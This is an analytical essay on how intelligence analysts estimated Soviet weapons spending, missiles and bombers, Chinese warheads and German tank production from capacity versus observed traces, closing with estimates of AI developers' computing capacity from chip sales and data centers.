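The next large correction was downward. Through the late 1970s, the CIA kept reporting that Soviet defense spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In April 1981, a study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to support the weapons in development and Soviet military requirements. But when analysts reviewed their estimates in 1982, they found that spending on weapons procurement had leveled off around 1975.

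The CIA published the finding in 1983. Noren recalls that it met strong resistance from senior people in the agency and the Defense Department, because President Reagan's own defense buildup was accelerating. If total spending had grown by 2 percent a year since 1975, an analyst who assumed 4.5 percent would have overestimated 1982 spending by nearly a fifth.

The DIA and the CIA disagreed about how fast Soviet military spending was growing. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983) reports that the CIA put growth in total military spending at 2 percent a year for 1978–81, while the DIA saw no slowdown and estimated 6 to 7 percent a year over the past decade. Kaplan's *CIA, Defense Unit Differ on Soviet Arms Budget* reports that the CIA thought weapons purchases might have risen slightly in 1983, while the DIA was almost certain that they had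 risen sharply and saw the start of a new trend.

Some of this disagreement was about what to measure. A 1984 CIA briefing memo, *Your Meeting with Your Military-Economic Advisory Panel (MEAP), 21 March 1984*, states that the two agencies' estimates were in "essential agreement" wherever they were comparable. Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* describes a confidential NATO study that also found growth of only 2 to 2.5 percent a year since 1976. The NATO study may not be independent confirmation, since it followed the American reassessment.

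Others thought even the CIA's earlier figures had been too low. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget*, William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst, held that Soviet weapons procurement had grown by 14 percent a year since 1970. At that rate, procurement in 1981 would have been 2.2 times its 1975 level, whereas by the CIA's new estimate it had hardly changed.

By 1986 the agencies had mostly settled the matter in the CIA's favor. In a joint report covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, they agreed on growth of 2 percent a year and dated the start of the slowdown to 1974, earlier than the CIA had first thought.

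The Soviet military could keep adding new weapons while procurement stayed flat. An army that buys 2,000 tanks every year from 1976 through 1983 gets 16,000 new tanks. Weapons can also improve while purchases level off. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1983) noted that military research and development had not slowed along with procurement. At the Heritage Foundation, Hamm (1983) argued that Soviet technological advances were narrowing the American lead and that the United States had to keep rebuilding its forces. Both points are compatible with the plateau, and both are reasons to look at the weapons themselves, which analysts had been counting all along.

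### Were the estimates too high?

The economist Franklyn Holzman had long criticized both agencies' spending estimates. In *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, Holzman (1994) discusses a committee that the House intelligence committee had appointed to review the CIA's work. The reviewers had "serious reservations" about some of the agency's methods and its style of reporting. Holzman argued that these had made the estimates too high, and he thought the reviewers had been too lenient.

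Holzman also argued that the exaggerated estimates led the United States to spend $500 billion to $800 billion more than was warranted between 1979 and 1988. That claim is harder to establish than the errors in the estimates. The CIA lowered its figures in the middle of that period, and officials who wanted the American buildup resisted the change. If they would have spent the money anyway, the estimates were mainly a justification for the spending.

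### Why purchases leveled off

In papers from 1983, the CIA gave several possible reasons for the plateau. New weapons might have run into technical delays, or factories might have been short of energy, raw materials and rail transport. Soviet leaders might also have decided to slow down.

A shortage was plausible even though weapons took a modest share of the economy. The CIA calculated in the 1980s that procurement was no more than 7 percent of GNP but used more than 25 percent of all machinery production. Procurement drew especially heavily on high-quality metals, precision machine tools and electronic components. A total in rubles doesn't show these bottlenecks, because a ruble of scarce electronics counts the same as a ruble of anything else.

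But a draft CIA paper, which the agency never issued, argued that the slower growth was most likely deliberate, built into the Soviet five-year plan for 1976–80. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, later suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have chosen slower growth because they saw the foreign threat as manageable and the existing level of procurement, already high, "as enough."

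## What a program could make and what it chooses to make

If Gates was right, Soviet factories could have made more weapons in the late 1970s, but Soviet leaders did not want them. That decision is the allocation link in the chain, and analysts cannot learn it by counting buildings, machines or rubles. American analysts had already misjudged such decisions twice in the 1950s, for long-range missiles and for heavy bombers.

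### A capacity for 500 missiles

In the year after August 1957, the Soviet Union test-fired at least four missiles about 3,500 nautical miles. US analysts concluded that it was developing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958 they issued an estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. They expected the first ten ICBMs to be operational in 1959. They also judged that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to have 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten.

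In a footnote, the analysts explained that they had "selected arbitrarily" the numbers 100 and 500 to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union needed or would stockpile. They also acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

The analysts estimated that the Soviets could have 500 missiles by 1962, and in the same paragraph they wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force "at the earliest practicable date." A reader could still reasonably have taken 500 for a forecast.

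The footnote was soon omitted. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a member of the White House staff, summarized a follow-up estimate in *Comparison of NIE 11–4–58 with NIE 11–4–57*. He wrote that the Soviets "could have" 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961, and did not mention that the number was arbitrary.

*An Analysis of Technical Factors in the Strategic Posture*, McMillan's briefing for the president, turned the figures into a chart. One curve followed the August estimate, and a lower one followed a November supplement that put the dates for 100 and 500 missiles about a year later. McMillan warned that charts "tend to make all data look like fact," but then used the curves to calculate how many American bombers would survive a Soviet attack. In the worse case, the fewest bombers survived in 1961, when, according to the briefing, the Soviets "are estimated to have about 500 missiles,"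 although the August estimate had given 500 only as the number they could have.

In 1959, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified to Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

### Estimating the likely program

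The next major estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, projected how many missiles the Soviet Union would probably deploy. Its main author was Edward Proctor, who later explained the ruble revision to Congress. The intelligence agencies approved it in February 1960.

The analysts first considered what Soviet planners might want. To be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. That would require a crash program, which would draw resources from other projects and might provoke American countermeasures. Even then, some American weapons would survive to retaliate. The analysts saw no sign of a crash program and doubted that Moscow would accept these drawbacks for such an uncertain advantage.

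The pace of testing also suggested a slower program. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The analysts settled on an estimate of 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961.

The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the majority's projection of 350 to 450 missiles on launchers by mid-1963. He thought Moscow wanted decisive military superiority, and he projected 640. He noted general agreement that Soviet industry could produce the force he expected for 1962. The dispute was about Soviet aims, so more evidence about factories could not have settled it.

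Thomas Gates, McElroy's successor, testified in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, explaining that analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators were suspicious of the new method. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told them that the agency also had more evidence than before. But the 1958 and 1960 figures were estimates of different things, so the difference between them did not show how much analysts had learned about Soviet missiles.

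By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on one likely program, and their new estimate offered three. It carried 36 dissenting footnotes.

| Estimate | ICBMs in mid-1961 | ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958, what the Soviets could have | 100–500 | – |
| February 1960, likely program | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force dissent | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | 200 |
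| August 1960, CIA director | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate of the likely Soviet missile program was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter note that its low figures assumed the output of one missile plant and its high figures the output of two. The analysts were now trying to predict what the Soviets would build, but they still based their numbers on what factories could produce.

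In September 1961, after satellites had photographed launch sites, the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

### Why Moscow stopped at four launchers

The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good rocket but an awkward weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities, and used very cold liquid propellant that could not stay in the missile for long. Its successor, the SS-7, needed far less support and used propellant that crews could store in the missile. According to the October 1963 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, the Soviet Union put the SS-6 on only four launchers, all at one complex, and deployed the SS-7 much more widely.

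American analysts had expected a large SS-6 force because the Soviets kept testing the missile. The tests were their strongest evidence, but the SS-6 was also the main booster for the Soviet space program. Continued flights showed that the Soviets wanted the rocket, but not that they wanted hundreds of them as weapons.

Moscow was also more concerned with Europe and Asia than the analysts had assumed. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 250 launchers for medium-range missiles by mid-1963. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and wrote that they had "difficulty in understanding the Soviet rationale" for so many. They had overestimated the number of missiles that could reach the United States and underestimated the number that could reach its allies. Someone who had correctly estimated the Soviet missile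 industry's total output could still have been badly wrong about ICBMs.

The 1963 estimate also lists cost and a shortage of skilled manpower among the main constraints on Soviet forces, but a bluff cost almost nothing. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told them in 1961 that the ICBM program was practically nonexistent and that Khrushchev wanted to make it look huge.

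Technical problems apparently caused part of the shortfall by interrupting the Soviet deployment of newer missiles in the summer and fall of 1962. The four launchers also don't prove that the 1958 estimate of capacity was wrong. The Soviet Union never tried to deploy 500 SS-6 missiles by 1962, so nobody knows whether it could have. Analysts rarely see a capability estimate tested, so they have few chances to learn whether they are good at making them.

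### Eight hundred bombers

The bomber estimates went wrong in much the same way a few years earlier. At a 1955 air display, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, this gave the impression of at least 20 aircraft. American analysts allowed for others out of service and concluded that there might be 40.

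In March 1956, analysts estimated how large an attack the Soviet Union could make on the United States in mid-1959. In the foreword, they said that they were describing forces the Soviets could acquire and probably would, but that they could not be confident of the outcome. A few pages later, they concluded, without repeating this warning, that the Soviet Union "will have some 400" Bisons and 300 Bears, the other Soviet heavy bomber.

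Another 1956 estimate projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by mid-1957, and 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. A 1957 estimate repeated the figure of 800, divided into 500 Bisons and 300 Bears, and Army intelligence objected. The Soviets had about 40 Bisons in October 1956. To reach 500 by mid-1960, they would have had to add more than ten a month, but they were building two or three. At three a month, they would have had about 175. The Army proposed a range of 180 to 500, with the low end based on current production and the high end on the most the factories could build.

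In May 1957 the CIA's Board of National Estimates compared the projection with the latest count:

| Heavy bombers in service | Projected for mid-1957 | Counted in May 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Bison | 90 | 35–45 |
| Bear | 130 | 30–40 |

In its memo *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), the board acknowledged that this cast doubt on the 800 bombers expected in 1960. But the count was a minimum, based on deliveries analysts had observed. There were also signs that production was finally rising at Plant 23, the Fili factory whose floor space the CIA was measuring that year. The board recommended against correcting the estimate immediately and wanted several more months of evidence.

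The estimates then fell quickly. In late 1957 the agencies expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, but in 1958 they expected only 100 to 200. John Eisenhower noted their explanation that the Soviets had probably decided within the last year or so not to build up rapidly with their present models. In October 1963 the agencies put the whole force at 180 to 205, including tankers.

Soviet aircraft factories were turning out large numbers of the Badger, a medium bomber that could hit targets in Europe and Asia but could reach most of the United States only on a one-way trip. The Soviets apparently never considered the Bison satisfactory and built fewer than 100.

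The bomber forecast rested on the assumption that Moscow urgently wanted to be able to strike the United States. The 1957 estimate called it unlikely that the Soviets would cut back heavy bombers before they had a substantial ICBM force. They did cut back, and then chose not to deploy their first ICBM in large numbers either. By 1963 American analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union was willing to accept limited intercontinental forces for a long time.

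### Silos and warheads in China

China's new missile silos pose the same problem today. In 2021 independent researchers revealed three silo fields in the Chinese desert, with room for up to 320 ICBMs. Filling them would take 320 warheads if each missile carried one, and 960 if each carried three. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). An analyst who assumed that China would fill every silo with a three-warhead missile and keep its older weapons would have predicted 1,250 warheads.

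The latest Pentagon report on China's military, released in December 2025, says the stockpile stayed in the "low 600s" through 2024 and production had slowed. It also says China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, or about a third. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) says a Federation of American Scientists team has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other sources. In mid-2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the arsenal at about 600 warheads, and SIPRI put it at 620, as reported in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026).

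China may need more time to load the rest. The Pentagon also reports that corruption left some silos with malfunctioning lids. Or China may intend to leave some silos empty. An attacker who can't tell which ones hold missiles has to aim at all of them, so even an empty silo offers some protection. Zhang thinks the main motive for the buildup is fear that American weapons could destroy China's forces before it could use them, which would fit either filling all the silos or leaving some empty.

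Plutonium capacity leaves just as much room for choice. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the first of the two new reactors on China's southeast coast joined the grid in early 2024 and has passed a week-long test at full power. The second could follow in 2027. Albright and colleagues estimated that the first reactor could make 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At that rate, the two reactors together could make 260 to 330 kilograms a year, enough for 65 to 82 warheads if each takes 4 kilograms.

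These reactors also belong to a civilian program. Russia supplies fuel for the first. The second may run on plutonium fuel from a new Chinese plant, according to the panel's *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026). It would then use up plutonium as well as make it. An outsider can calculate how much plutonium the reactors could make, but China's government decides how much of it goes into weapons.

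It is not even clear that China needs more plutonium. The Pentagon has said that it may, in order to have more than 1,000 warheads. Albright and colleagues consider this uncertain because outsiders do not know China's existing stock, how many warheads it will build, or how much plutonium each one takes. Zhang's earlier estimate of the stock was 2.9 tonnes, plus or minus 0.6. The number of warheads it could supply depends heavily on the amount in each:

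| Plutonium per warhead | From 2.3 tonnes | From 2.9 tonnes | From 3.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 770 | 970 | 1,170 |
| 4 kg | 575 | 725 | 875 |
| 5 kg | 460 | 580 | 700 |

The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number from the mid-2026 counts, China would have to add roughly 85 to 115 a year. In its 2022 report, the Pentagon projected 1,500 by 2035, assuming that China kept modernizing at the same pace, but it has not repeated that projection since.

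So far this looks like another case in which visible capacity exceeds output, but forecasters have also underestimated China's stockpile. In 2020 the Pentagon put it in the low 200s of warheads and expected it to at least double by 2030. It had roughly tripled by 2024. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China "has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made."

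Zhang offers an explanation for both the long restraint and the sudden growth. China built its older force against the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s it stopped building weapons and producing fissile material once its leaders thought they could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 they came to see the United States as their main adversary, and in 2015–16 they decided on a much larger force. If Zhang is right, they made that decision about four years before work on the silos began, and a forecaster who looked only at China's modest arsenal in 2019 would have extrapolated from a policy they had already abandoned.

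### The case for capability, and the reply

China's buildup illustrates the main argument for capability estimates. Leaders can change their minds in a day, and outsiders may not find out for years. Defenses take years to build, so a military planner who waits for proof of hostile intent may start too late. Governments can hide or fake their intentions, as Khrushchev did, but large factories are harder to hide.

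A planner can also use a capability estimate without expecting the worst. For example, McMillan's briefing was loosely worded about 500 missiles, but it recommended sheltering American bombers and dispersing missiles. These steps seemed relatively simple and would make the United States safer whether the Soviets built 500 missiles or four. An attacker needed about five missiles to be certain of destroying a group of unprotected bombers. If the bombers had strong shelters, the same kind of missile would have to land much closer, so the attacker would need nearly 200.

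A country that could carry out any one of several weapons programs usually can't carry out all of them. Analysts wrote in 1958 that each Soviet missile program seemed feasible on its own, but that competition from the others might slow or stop it. A planner who prepares for the largest possible missile, bomber and submarine forces all at once is preparing for an enemy with several times the resources of the real one.

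A government that decides to build more weapons can't produce them immediately. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, judged that building a force of 500 ICBMs by the dates in the estimates would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. An effort that large should have left signs well before the missiles were ready. A planner most needs to know how much a rival could build between the first visible sign of a buildup and the time when defenses could be ready. That depends on how well the planner's side can observe the rival. In 1960 American spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union, so it was reasonable to give capability more weight than it would deserve today.

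Preparing for the largest force China could build can also make that force more likely. Zhang argues that the size of China's buildup will depend heavily on the missile defenses and offensive weapons that the United States chooses to build. If that is right, the United States gives China a reason to build the largest possible force when it treats that force as a forecast and arms against it.

These objections are strongest against expensive programs. Sheltering bombers because the Soviets could have 500 missiles is a cheap precaution. Building hundreds of extra missiles for the same reason is a much larger commitment and should depend on evidence that the Soviets are actually building theirs. But estimating intentions doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the number of missiles, as the forecast of 140 to 200 ICBMs showed.

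### Keeping "could" from becoming "will"

In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, proposed in a footnote that the estimate give two figures for mid-1961: the largest ICBM force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. Readers would then have been less likely to confuse the two.

The conditions should also be in the same sentence as the number, since people who repeat a number tend to leave its footnotes behind. The 1958 estimate could have said:

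> We have no direct evidence that the Soviet Union is preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. If it gave them priority over its other weapons, it could have 500 in 1961 or 1962. We chose 500 to illustrate its capacity, and we do not know how many it wants.

This is longer than "the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962," but someone summarizing it would have to remove the conditions deliberately. A similar statement about China would be that it has probably loaded more than 100 of its 320 new silos, that filling the rest with single-warhead missiles would take up to 220 more warheads, and that outsiders do not know whether it plans to fill them.

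A capability estimate is also easier to judge alongside the current rate of production. The Army's objection to the bomber forecast was persuasive because it compared the ten Bisons a month the forecast required with the two or three the Soviets were building.

The estimate of what a program will probably do needs its own range, which should allow for the program choosing to build very little. Even the lowest of the three programs in the August 1960 estimate reached 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, more than twice the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

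## Checking an estimate against traces of the output

American estimates of the Soviet missile force came close to the truth only after satellites had photographed the launch sites. A launch site is a trace of the output, something the product leaves where outsiders can find it. Other traces are the serial number on a captured tank, a bomber parked at a base, fallout from a test or, for an AI developer, a released model. An analyst who counts captured tanks doesn't need to know how many machines the factory has or how well they run, because those tanks have already passed through every stage of production. But outsiders rarely find all the traces, so they have to work out what share they have found.

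### Serial numbers on German tanks

In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began estimating German arms production from the markings on captured equipment. Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) describes their method and compares their estimates with German records.

Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 upward without gaps, and an outsider captures *k* of them at random. The highest number among them is *m*, so the army has made at least *m* tanks. It has probably made a few more, because the outsider is unlikely to have captured the very last one. The gaps in the sample suggest how many more. Up to number *m* there are *m* − *k* tanks that the outsider has not seen, and they fall into *k* gaps, one before each captured tank. The average gap is therefore *m*/*k* − 1. Adding one more gap of that size above *m* gives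 the estimate:

**N = m + m/k − 1**

Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* uses a sample of 15 tanks with serial numbers from 3 to 242. The average gap is 242/15 − 1, or about 15, so the estimated total is 242 + 15 = 257. The true total in the example is 271. Doubling the average serial number, which is about 118.5, gives a total of about 237, which is impossible because tank 242 exists.

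The formula's typical error is roughly the total number of tanks divided by *k* + 1, where *k* is the number captured. That is about 6 percent of the total for 15 captured tanks and 17 percent for five. This percentage hardly depends on the total, so with 15 captured tanks it would be nearly the same for an army of 27,000.

An analyst also needs dates to get a monthly rate. German tires carried a letter for the month, and some manufacturers took the letters from a word. Fulda, for example, used the twelve letters of FULDAMUNSTER. Once analysts had worked out these codes, they could see how far the serial numbers advanced from one month to the next.

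Tanks were harder because their chassis numbers had gaps. The Germans gave manufacturers separate bands of numbers and began a new block of 100 whenever a model changed, leaving the rest of the old block unused. The analysts detected this from the last two digits. If every block had been full, about a quarter of the numbers in the sample would have fallen in each quarter of a block. For the Mark II tank, 42 percent fell in the first quarter and only 10 percent in the last. The analysts used such patterns to estimate how full the blocks were. Gearbox numbers ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so the analysts could update an estimate from one or two new tanks, after allowing for spares.

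Irregular serial numbers can hide a program's output from outsiders who don't know the numbering scheme. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) finds that when a sample is small compared with the number of gaps in the numbering, information about the gaps reduces the estimate's mean squared error by several orders of magnitude.

The table compares the results for monthly tank production with what American and British intelligence agencies believed in August 1942:

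| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The conventional estimates were 4.5 to 8 times too high. The serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high for June 1940, but only 10 and 4 percent too low for the other two months.

Ruggles and Brodie do not explain how the agencies arrived at their tank figures, so the table does not necessarily compare serial numbers with factory capacity. They write that some Allied analysts made early estimates of total German production by extrapolating prewar data using British or American experience. Others began with the German order of battle, the list of units in the army, and added up the equipment that each unit was supposed to have. Ruggles and Brodie also blame a myth of German invincibility that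 took hold after the quick victories in Poland and France.

### When the sample misleads

Ruggles and Brodie compared serial-number estimates for seven types of equipment with German records. More than 90 percent of the estimates were good enough to use, and the few with large errors were all too low. For example, Allied field teams neglected to record markings on assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis), and the resulting estimates of production were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943.

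The first count of V-2 rockets came to at least 670, but Germany had made 1,900. The Germans had numbered their early test rockets in a separate series and never fired them at England or Belgium, so no fragments of them turned up there. Later estimates covered only new production and were within 17 percent of the actual figure.

The largest overestimate was for the V-1 flying bomb, which was not among the seven types. Its final assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so analysts relied on the serial numbers on its components. From these they estimated that Germany had made 18,000 flying bombs in June and July 1944. It had probably made no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly while the component factories kept going. Component serial numbers measure an input, so an estimate based on them can miss a bottleneck, just as one based on a count of machines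 can.

Counting an input this way can still work. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the analysts had only two Panthers to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and each tire bore its mold's number. One manufacturer's highest mold number was 77 in a sample of about 20 tires, which suggests about 80 molds. British manufacturers advised on how many tires a mold could produce. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The actual figure was 276. The analysts had assumed that the molds ran at full capacity, so this was a capacity estimate that happened to be right. It had more support than most capacity estimates because the tires on the captured tanks showed that the molds were in use and what they were making. The analysts also checked it against the ratio of molds to production for other German tanks.

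### Other traces

Traces differ in how much of the chain they let an analyst skip:

| Trace | Links it bypasses | What the analyst still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers on finished products | All | Gaps in the numbering, and types missing from the sample |
| New aircraft leaving a plant | All | Departures nobody saw |
| Aircraft photographed at bases | All | Aircraft at other bases |
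| Launchers photographed by satellite | All | Launchers in areas not photographed, and missiles per launcher |
| Inspectors' records of material in and out | Rated yield, utilisation and efficiency | Production at undeclared plants, and later use of the material |
| Debris from a test | None for quantity, but it identifies the material | How much more material there is |

Bomber production at the Fili plant in Moscow left several traces, which Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Observers outside the plant could hear new Bisons taking off and often see them. The aircraft flew to a nearby base and did not come back, so each takeoff was a delivery. Kaplan writes that US Air Force analysts believed the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. They based this partly on the plant's floor space, an assumed second shift and the usual gains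 from experience. The belief also suited their assumption that Moscow wanted about 500 bombers.

CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers in photographs taken from outside the plant. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which left too little time for the plant to have built the missing aircraft. The economists concluded that each batch contained five aircraft, so production was about half the official estimate.

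The Air Force objected that the sample was too small. But if the plant had built aircraft in batches of ten, half of the tail numbers would have ended in 5 through 9, and the chance of missing all of those in ten random sightings is about 1 in 1,000. The objection is convincing only if the economists had very few tail numbers or the photographs favored the first half of each batch.

At the July 1955 air display, the Soviets controlled what the observers saw. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed the theory that the same Bison bombers flew past twice. But even if each plane flew past only once, the display could have misled the Air Force, because the Soviets may have been flying every Bison they had.

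American U-2 spy planes gave analysts a sample that the Soviets had not arranged. In the summer of 1956 they photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force more B-52s, according to *Metz, France*, a museum article. Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War* cautions that the empty bases did not by themselves settle what the Soviets were producing. The Soviets had about 40 Bisons that October, so the nine bases were a poor sample of the fleet. A U-2 also photographed the Fili plant, but *Metz, France* reports that clouds almost completely hid Moscow that day. No U-2 flew over the city again.

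Inspectors' measurements allow much closer estimates. At Natanz, their records of the gas going in and out let outsiders calculate the plant's actual output without knowing the rating of its centrifuges. But such records cover only plants that a country has declared, and their accuracy depends on the scales. Debris is the least useful trace for estimating quantity. Fallout from China's 1964 test showed that the device contained uranium rather than the expected plutonium, but one explosion proves only that a program had enough material for one device. A test deep underground may release almost no debris.

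### Missiles without a factory

CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) explains why US intelligence agencies were less certain about Soviet missiles than about Soviet bombers. The agencies based their estimates of current bomber strength mainly on good information about production and the units that flew the aircraft. For missiles, they relied much more on indirect evidence and on their understanding of Soviet military thinking.

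*Evaluation of Evidence on Soviet ICBM Production* (1960), by the Guided Missile and Astronautics Intelligence Committee, describes a working group's search for the factory making Soviet ICBMs. The group studied flights to the test range, 80-foot railroad cars and tall assembly halls. It identified the Moscow plant that had probably built the prototypes but could not identify any factory producing the missiles in series. It was still fairly confident that one existed, because test launches had risen from less than one a month to between 1.5 and 2 a month in late 1959, more than it thought a development workshop could supply.

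Launches set a minimum for production, but estimating the total requires assuming a ratio of missiles built to missiles launched. American programs in their third year had built about 2.5 missiles for every one they launched. At that ratio, the 30 Soviet ICBM launches up to April 1960 would imply production of 75 missiles. The group warned that the American ratio might not apply, since the Soviets could be setting aside a very different share of their missiles for military use.

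The group did find one serial number. The Soviets had exhibited a Lunik moon rocket in New York and Mexico City, and markings on its last stage indicated it was the fifth one made. Putting that single number, 5, into the tank formula gives an estimate of nine. But with one number the typical error is more than half the total, and the Soviets had chosen which rocket to display.

By June 1961, analysts had examined about 100 areas where ICBMs might be and had not confirmed any launch site away from the test range. They could not tell whether there were few sites or they had not looked in the right places. They also noted that they usually learned the scale of a Soviet construction program one or two years after it began. Since a launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build, a new one could be almost ready before they knew about it.

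Satellite photographs resolved most of this within three months. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September estimate, reports good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas. Of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two were in places that analysts had not suspected. The new range was 10 to 25 launchers, and its high end allowed for any complexes that the satellites had missed. The new evidence lowered the ICBM estimate, but it also confirmed that the Soviets had a large force of medium-range missiles, with about 250 to 300 launchers.

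### Reconciling two estimates

An analyst who has evidence of both inputs and traces can use each to check the other:

1. Estimate output from the inputs, writing down a value for every link in the chain.
2. Estimate output from the traces without adjusting the result toward the first figure. Note whether it is a total or only a minimum.
3. Put both estimates in the same units and for the same period.
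4. If the input estimate is higher, check whether the traces could be incomplete. Then look for idle time, losses, a bottleneck or a different allocation. If the trace estimate is higher, look for missing inputs or a yield that is too low, and check that nobody has counted the same product twice.
5. For each possible explanation, work out what else an observer should see if it is true, and look for that.

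The last step matters because several links can explain the same gap. If Fili was making half as many Bisons as its floor space suggested, it might have been working one shift instead of two, or giving half its space to another aircraft. Workers leaving late at night would count against the first explanation, and the second would be less likely if no other new aircraft appeared.

Analysts can also easily keep a wrong estimate despite contrary evidence. Allied analysts had a low count of German assault guns based on the chassis, and a second, correct count based on the serial numbers of the guns themselves, but they did not adopt the second. American analysts likewise kept their belief about the Lanzhou hall after China's first nuclear test.

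Estimates of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 illustrate the comparison. In June the agencies calculated that one large factory, making 10 to 15 missiles a month at its peak, could have supplied 125 to 200 for military use by the middle of the year. In September they estimated that there were 10 to 25 launchers. Even two missiles per launcher, one ready and one in reserve, would make only 20 to 50 missiles, so the input estimate was 2.5 to 10 times as large.

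Missed launch sites could explain part of the gap, but the agencies thought the main reason was a Soviet decision to deploy only a few of the first ICBMs and wait for a better one. In that case the better missile should have been in testing, whereas if the first missile had been a technical failure, its tests should have gone badly. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, the fuller text of the September estimate, counts 39 launches from the test range between January and mid-September 1961. Thirteen used the first ICBM or essentially the same booster, and all but one succeeded. The other 26 were of new types.

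## Estimating how much computing an AI developer uses for research

The training run that produces a released AI model usually takes only a small part of the computing its developer uses for research. The rest goes into running experiments, generating data and training models that the developer never releases. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the total from inputs, mainly chips and the electricity that powers them.

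The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry and publishes its calculations line by line. Epoch estimates the computing capacity available to each large developer. Developers use less than this for research, because they use much of their capacity to answer customers' requests and some of it stands idle.

### Counting chips, buildings and power

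Chip sales give the best worldwide total. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. But the number of chips sold exceeds the number in use, because a chip counted as sold may still be in transit, in storage or not yet connected to power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two.

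Sales figures also don't show who uses the chips, so observers study data centers. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the power, computing and construction timelines of large ones. The largest it had found when it summarized its results was Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Epoch AI estimated that the campus had about 1.1 gigawatts of power, computing equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, and capital costs of about $35 billion. A developer may also rent chips at dozens of ordinary sites, and satellite images don't show whose programs are running inside a data center.

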